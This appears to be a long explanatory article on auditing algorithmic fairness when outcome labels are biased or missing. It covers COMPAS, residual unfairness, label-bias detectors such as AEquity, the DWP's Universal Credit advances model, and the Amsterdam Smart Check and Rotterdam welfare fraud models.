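For COMPAS, the researchers assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants but that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. If these reoffenders made up 4 percent of white defendants, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration, depending on their scores. At 7 percent, it would fail regardless of their scores. It would also fail another test, which compares the races separately at each of the ten score levels, with just 20 uncaught reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8.

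The analysis also tests a popular defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates result only from different reoffending rates. If 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, the two races would have reoffended equally often. But for most ways of distributing these unrecorded reoffenders across the risk scores, the gaps in error rates would be larger than those in the recorded data.

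Missing offences could also make a fair score look biased. A risk score that researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would pass the test at each score level if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders (6.9 percent of all white reoffenders) had reoffended without it being recorded. A court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias might therefore make a fair score biased.

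These are close to worst cases, because the hidden reoffenders have to fall at particular scores. The results show that the findings are fragile, but not that they are wrong. The direction of the bias is also an assumption. Fogliato's later study of violent incidents found that police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for robbery and assault, so for those crimes more of the hidden reoffenders might be Black.

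### Unfairness that remains after an adjustment

Records can also omit outcomes because an earlier decision prevented anyone from seeing them. Kallus and Zhou, whom Fogliato and colleagues cite, showed in 2018 that a model adjusted to be fair on such records can still be unfair to the wider population, a problem they called residual unfairness.

Suppose two groups each include 1,000 people who would repay a loan, 500 with strong files and 500 with middling ones. In the past, loan officers approved all 1,000 in group A. In group B, they approved all 500 with strong files but only 100 with middling ones. The lender therefore knows of 1,000 good borrowers in group A and 600 in group B.

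The lender builds a model and sets a separate threshold for each group, so that the model accepts 80 percent of the known good borrowers in both. That is 800 people in group A and 480 in group B, where the model can reach that number by accepting only strong files. The audit shows 80 percent in each group, but the model accepts 80 percent of everyone who would repay in group A and 48 percent in group B.

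The adjustment fails because the old officers held group B to a higher standard, so its known borrowers are unusually strong. The failure harms the same people the officers turned away. If the officers had approved 600 good borrowers chosen at random from group B, the known borrowers would have resembled the rest and the adjustment would have worked.

### Choosing an audit design

Because the usual comparison can overstate or understate unfairness, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records, or at least a test that depends less on them.

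| Design | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome measure | A second measure, such as blood tests, for people in every group | Any fault that both measures share |
| Random checks | Authority to check people whom nobody suspects | Prejudice among those who do the checking, and problems in small groups |
| Changing only the apparent group | Access to the system and realistic test cases | Bias that enters through the label or other inputs |
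| Data-based detector | The records and people's group membership | Errors that affect all of a group's records alike |

The first two designs can reveal a biased label directly and are preferable where an institution can afford them. Both still require knowing each person's group, and guessing it from names and addresses adds errors.

Experiments that change only the group an applicant appears to belong to, such as submitting the same application under a man's name and then a woman's, are cheaper. They give strong evidence of one kind of discrimination because nothing else differs between the two applications. But the care management algorithm that predicted medical costs did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The algorithm would have passed such a test even though it ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients.

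#### AEquity

Data-based detectors are meant to find biased labels without new measurements. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) introduced one called AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and tracks how fast the errors shrink as more patients are added. It uses this trend to estimate how much data the network needs to learn each group. If the amounts are very different for Black and white patients with the same label, the label may be identifying different kinds of people in each group.

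The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the care management data. When they used predicted total cost to define high-risk patients, the amount of data needed differed between Black and white patients by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a logarithmic scale). When they used chronic conditions instead, the difference was not statistically significant. AEquity therefore identified the biased label from 3 percent of the available data, though the researchers already knew which label was biased.

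They also used the method to decide which patients' chest X-rays to collect. This cut the gap in AUC between Black and white patients by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending on the diagnosis. Some of these percentages make the results look better than they are. The largest reduction was for enlarged hearts, where the AUC was already 0.76 for white patients and 0.75 for Black patients. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed but the model became less accurate for both groups. The clearest success was for partly collapsed lungs, where the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and rose slightly to 0.70 for white patients.

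A difference in AEquity values shows that two groups' data differ, which can happen even when every label is right. In a third test, on a national health survey, the groups differed less when the researchers predicted death within five years than within one year, so they chose five years. But death within one year is a different outcome from death within five years, not a faulty record of it. A hospital that wants to know who is in immediate danger would be predicting something else if it switched to five years to make the groups look alike.

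That test also departed from the method's published rule. White people had the higher value (7.0, against 6.6 for Black people), so the researchers should have collected more data on white people, but they collected more on Black people. The gap in accuracy shrank, but it is hard to credit the rule for that.

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference on its own. If it exposes a distorted label, someone still has to obtain a better one.

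#### Suspicious outlines in images

Another detector flags individual labels that seem wrong. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, applied the idea to software that outlines features in a picture, such as a tumour or a patch of diseased skin. People draw the training outlines and may draw them too tightly or too loosely for some groups of patients.

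The method trains a model on part of the data, uses it to trace the remaining images, and repeats this until every image has been traced. It then marks the pixels where the model's prediction has high confidence but differs from the human outline. A group with many such pixels may have poor labels. The direction of the difference suggests whether the human outlines are too large or too small.

To test it, the researchers took 30,000 pictures of faces and shrank the outlines on a chosen share of the women's pictures. They then compared how well the model's outlines overlapped with the resulting labels and with the original outlines.

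| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap between men and women, using the altered labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

As the labels got worse, an ordinary audit would have reported slight progress while the true gap tripled.

The detector did better with moderate corruption. The rate of suspected errors in women's pictures rose from 3.1 percent with no shrinking to 15.0 percent when half of the outlines were shrunk, while the men's rate stayed around 3 percent. The detector also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, both signals weakened, because the model had learned that women's outlines are small and its predictions no longer differed from them.

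It also had trouble with other images. On pictures of cells where the bias affected about 4 percent of pixels, the suspected error rate barely changed. On photographs of skin, the rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The labels for darker skin could be worse, or its lesions could just be harder to trace. An expert would have to look at the pictures to find out.

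Once someone knows which group has the better outlines, the model can learn to draw everyone's outlines in that group's style. When half of the women's outlines had been shrunk, this approach reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. Standard fairness adjustments, which relied on the altered labels, left it at 5.6 to 5.8 points.

### What the British government discloses about benefit checks

Outsiders can seldom run any of these audits on a government system, so they depend on what the government publishes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and a model scores these requests for fraud risk. Requests with high scores go to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them.

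The department's early audits were slow to become public. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes one from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law. The audit found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department went to court to keep details about the model's data risks secret.

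In July 2025 DWP itself published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups' requests to staff and how often staff then refused the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means that a group's rate matched its comparison group's.

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referrals | Ratio of correct referrals |
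|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people aged 66 and over the ratio of referrals was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.)

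The assessment gives ratios without the percentages behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate. The ratios do set a minimum for how much the false positive share differs between groups. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and a smaller portion of their referrals were correct, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to face a mistaken referral. For non-UK nationals the figure is about 2.3 times or more, even though their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals. As in the disagreement over COMPAS, the model's treatment of non-UK nationals looks fair by the false discovery rate and unfair by the false positive share.

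Having both ratios above 1, or both below 1, is weak evidence of fairness, though the department treats it as a good sign. The model passes that test for couples, but its referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as its referrals of single claimants, which suggests that it exaggerates couples' risk.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. It noted that a mistaken referral typically delays payment by one day, so the harm is limited for people whom staff then approve. An honest person whom staff wrongly refuse is worse off, and the audit counts that refusal as a success for the model.

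The department partly protects against this by not telling staff that a request came from the model and by mixing in a random sample of requests with low scores. Breaking down the results from that sample by group would help to show whose fraud the model misses and how often it wrongly flags each group. But the assessment uses the sample only to report that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection.

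The department tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. It requires answers from at least 70 percent of people before it analyses a characteristic, and too few people with high scores had answered the optional questions. The assessment therefore cannot show how the model affects disabled people or people of different races.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, was more easily satisfied. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed its inquiry in August after seeing classified information. The department had assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. But a model can treat groups differently without being told who belongs to which, as the admissions study showed for gender. The IMA had discussed the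 2025 assessment with the department, yet the IMA's published summary doesn't mention the ratio of 2.27.

On 9 October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals officials upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It listed other measures against fraud but gave none of the figures. The wording may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to staff, who decide on them before payment. But the department had already published ratios by age, which the answer did not mention.

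Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which helps choose existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions. The stakes are larger than for advances. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect these reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

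A live test is a good time to collect the data the advances audit lacked. The department could review some claims at random, whatever their score, and ask the people reviewed for their ethnicity and any disability. A second official could recheck a sample of the results without knowing the first decision. If the department then published the counts for each group, others could calculate all the measures and debate which ones matter.

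## A full case: Amsterdam's check of welfare applications

Amsterdam was much more open than the DWP. In 2023 the city gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports the code and documents for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city later ran the journalists' tests on its data. Outsiders can therefore follow this system from its training data to its cancellation.

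### The aim and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments can be delayed in the meantime. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

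The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the caseworkers. One city document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They dropped age after the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score.

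Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for further investigation, but a high score did not lead to automatic rejection. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated the application and a third made the decision.

### Labels from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the training data had labels only for people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

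The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An application could also be "investigation-worthy" and turn out to involve no wrongdoing. If officials had been quicker to find foreigners' applications suspicious, the model would have learned the same pattern.

### The first test

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

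| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

As in the dispute over COMPAS, a defender and a critic of the model could both be right. Its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, so a defender could argue that it seemed to flag Dutch applicants on less evidence. A critic could reply that, among applicants whose files were in order, non-Dutch people had a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch people.

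The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only 7 percent of applicants, so the applications in this set were unusually doubtful, and an ordinary applicant's risk could be quite different.

The gap was wider between nationalities grouped as Western and non-Western. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

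#### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials had considered how an unjustified investigation affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

Their choice is also practical, because an auditor can calculate the false positive share using outcomes only for the applications the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many unflagged applications were in order, and nobody investigates most unflagged applications.

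But wrongly flagging the same share of each group does not protect honest applicants equally. If the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged in the test had fallen to the Dutch level of 13.70 percent, non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch ones. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so the same rate of mistakes across the whole group would have fallen on fewer people.

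### Reweighting the training data

To weaken the link between nationality and the label, and so reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. (This method, called reweighting, can also correct an unrepresentative sample.) The numbers below are invented, but the weights move in the same directions as the city's.

1. *Sort the cases.* Suppose there are 100 past cases with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy.
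2. *Set the weights.* Each investigation-worthy Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each other Western case as 0.83. For non-Western cases the weights are the other way round, 0.83 for the investigation-worthy and 1.25 for the rest.
3. *Retrain the model.* Each group now counts as 50 investigation-worthy cases and 50 others. An input that only gives away nationality no longer helps to predict the label.
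4. *Test again.* Compare the groups' false positive shares under the new model.

The method trains the model to disregard the overall difference between the two groups, whether that difference came from prejudiced officials or from real differences in the applications. It does not correct any individual label.

In testing, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

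Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. In the invented example, half of the non-Western cases count as investigation-worthy after reweighting, but the share could be 60 percent among women and 40 percent among men.

#### The effect on parents

Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before the reweighting, and the gap was wider afterwards. Lighthouse Reports suggests that making the model fairer by nationality made it less fair to parents, which is plausible because the new weights changed how much every input mattered. The city had not noticed the gap because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

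#### Does narrowing one gap widen another?

The reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate. When base rates differ, an imperfect system can't be equal on every measure at once, but several gaps can still narrow together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls such a result mathematically guaranteed under these conditions and says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

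Suppose the city had kept its original model and cancelled one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The table shows, in percentage points, the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, calculated from the first test.

| Measure | Original gap | Gap after cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
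| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Investigation-worthy cases missed | 14.8 | 3.0 |

This policy would narrow four gaps and widen none, but it would still be a bad policy because it treats people differently by nationality and discards correct flags along with wrong ones. A more accurate model could do better. If new inputs let the model avoid 80 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 70 per 1,000 Dutch applicants, the gap in the false discovery rate would fall to 2.8 percentage points, and the gaps in the other three fairness measures would also narrow.

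Amsterdam's trade-off therefore resulted from this particular reweighting. Another correction might have had a smaller side effect, and the city could have compared several before choosing one.

### The 2023 pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

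The model's bias had reversed. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations increased, but the share that were warranted hardly rose.

According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with the account from Lighthouse Reports, because more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because the organization has published the counts behind it.

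In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered these costs in about three months, but the projection depended on the model outperforming the caseworkers.

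#### What could explain the results

Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, which made the model's scores too high for ordinary applications. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance that an application deserves investigation when half of all applications do. If only 7 percent of ordinary applications deserve it, and those that do and those that don't each look the same as before, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 9 percent. In the pilot, wrong flags became much more common relative to missed cases, which fits this explanation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

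The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model ran on ordinary applications. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. The staff who judged whether each flag was right may also have been less willing to confirm flags on women and Dutch people, which would make more of those flags look wrong.

Chance could also have contributed to the difference. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22 percent higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference of that size would occur about 15 percent of the time. That may be why the city's evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated.

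The pilot's results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The city could have tested them by running both versions of the model on the same new applications and having a second team judge a random sample without seeing the scores.

### The limits of the audit

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. Its journalists had to trust those totals, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

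The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the conclusions essentially the same, but small changes in the gaps, including the one for parents, deserve some caution.

The totals covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender, citizenship or parenthood, so they cannot show whether de Zwart was right about women with a migration background. Every error rate also depends on staff's subjective judgements about which applications deserved investigation.

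### Rotterdam's earlier system

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose existing welfare recipients for investigation. The model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by risk, and in an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The city had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it never ran the code. It said it suspended the model because similar internal assessments later found bias it could not remove.

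The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and caseworkers' opinions, some about a person's appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language. One of these used codes for 265 languages, and many people had the code 0, whose meaning the city admitted it did not understand.

Age affected the model's scores most, and young people got higher scores. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. The city's evaluation found the model only 50 percent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

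Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and the training data, which Rotterdam had disclosed by accident. To test an input, the journalists made copies of the data that differed only in that input, ran the model on each copy and counted how many people scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. When they gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother in financial difficulty, it flagged more than five times as many as when everyone was a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

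This shows how the model worked but not how often it was wrong, because the journalists did not have the labels and could not calculate false positives for any group. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients, so real scores would have been lower. Some of the altered records may also describe kinds of people who are very rare, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

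van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have foreseen the bias by examining its inputs against the history of Dutch welfare policy, which long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. An input for language skills or past relationships would certainly have stood out. Amsterdam did review its inputs in advance, though, and its first model still wrongly flagged more migrants. Reviewing the inputs can catch the obvious problems, but the model's results still have to be tested.

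### Whether to use risk scores for welfare fraud

People who followed Smart Check closely drew opposite lessons from it. De Zwart thinks the city applied every recommended safeguard to an idea that was bad from the start. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. The Participation Council had raised similar objections in March 2022. It estimated that around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and thought that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

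Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers with their own biases. The city tested the old process and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people.

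De Zwart's point about combinations of groups is a weak reason to prefer caseworkers, who can also be unfair to migrant women in ways nobody has measured. His point about need is stronger. A city that subjects applicants to a new system should be able to show some benefit, and according to Lighthouse Reports' figures there was none. But the pilot used a badly set threshold, so it does not show that a better version would also have failed. The city could have kept testing the system as it did in 2022, when a flag had no consequences for the applicant.

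A third position is to allow risk scores under strict conditions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) contains the advice of a committee that studied the Rotterdam case for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The committee recommends models simple enough to explain to the person selected, and continuous random checks to reveal bias. It would exclude postcode, gender, literacy and number of children, but allow missed appointments and age, which Amsterdam did not allow. It also warns that profiles written by human experts can discriminate.

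Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a similar view in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She argues that a fairness method can measure a difference between groups but cannot establish whether there is a good reason for it. She thinks such systems could work in some cases if done properly, but that this may be so costly that it is better to prevent fraud in the first place.

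Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an application is flagged. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more inputs if the city used the scores to help people correct their applications. De Zwart suggests an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake by that system might mean an unnecessary letter, rather than the visit from an investigator that could follow a mistake by Smart Check.

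Stopping Smart Check did not remove the bias in the old process. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, lists the safeguards against bias in welfare decisions. A second person checks each decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The department does not ask about or record applicants' origin, which keeps that information from influencing decisions but makes bias by origin harder to detect. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
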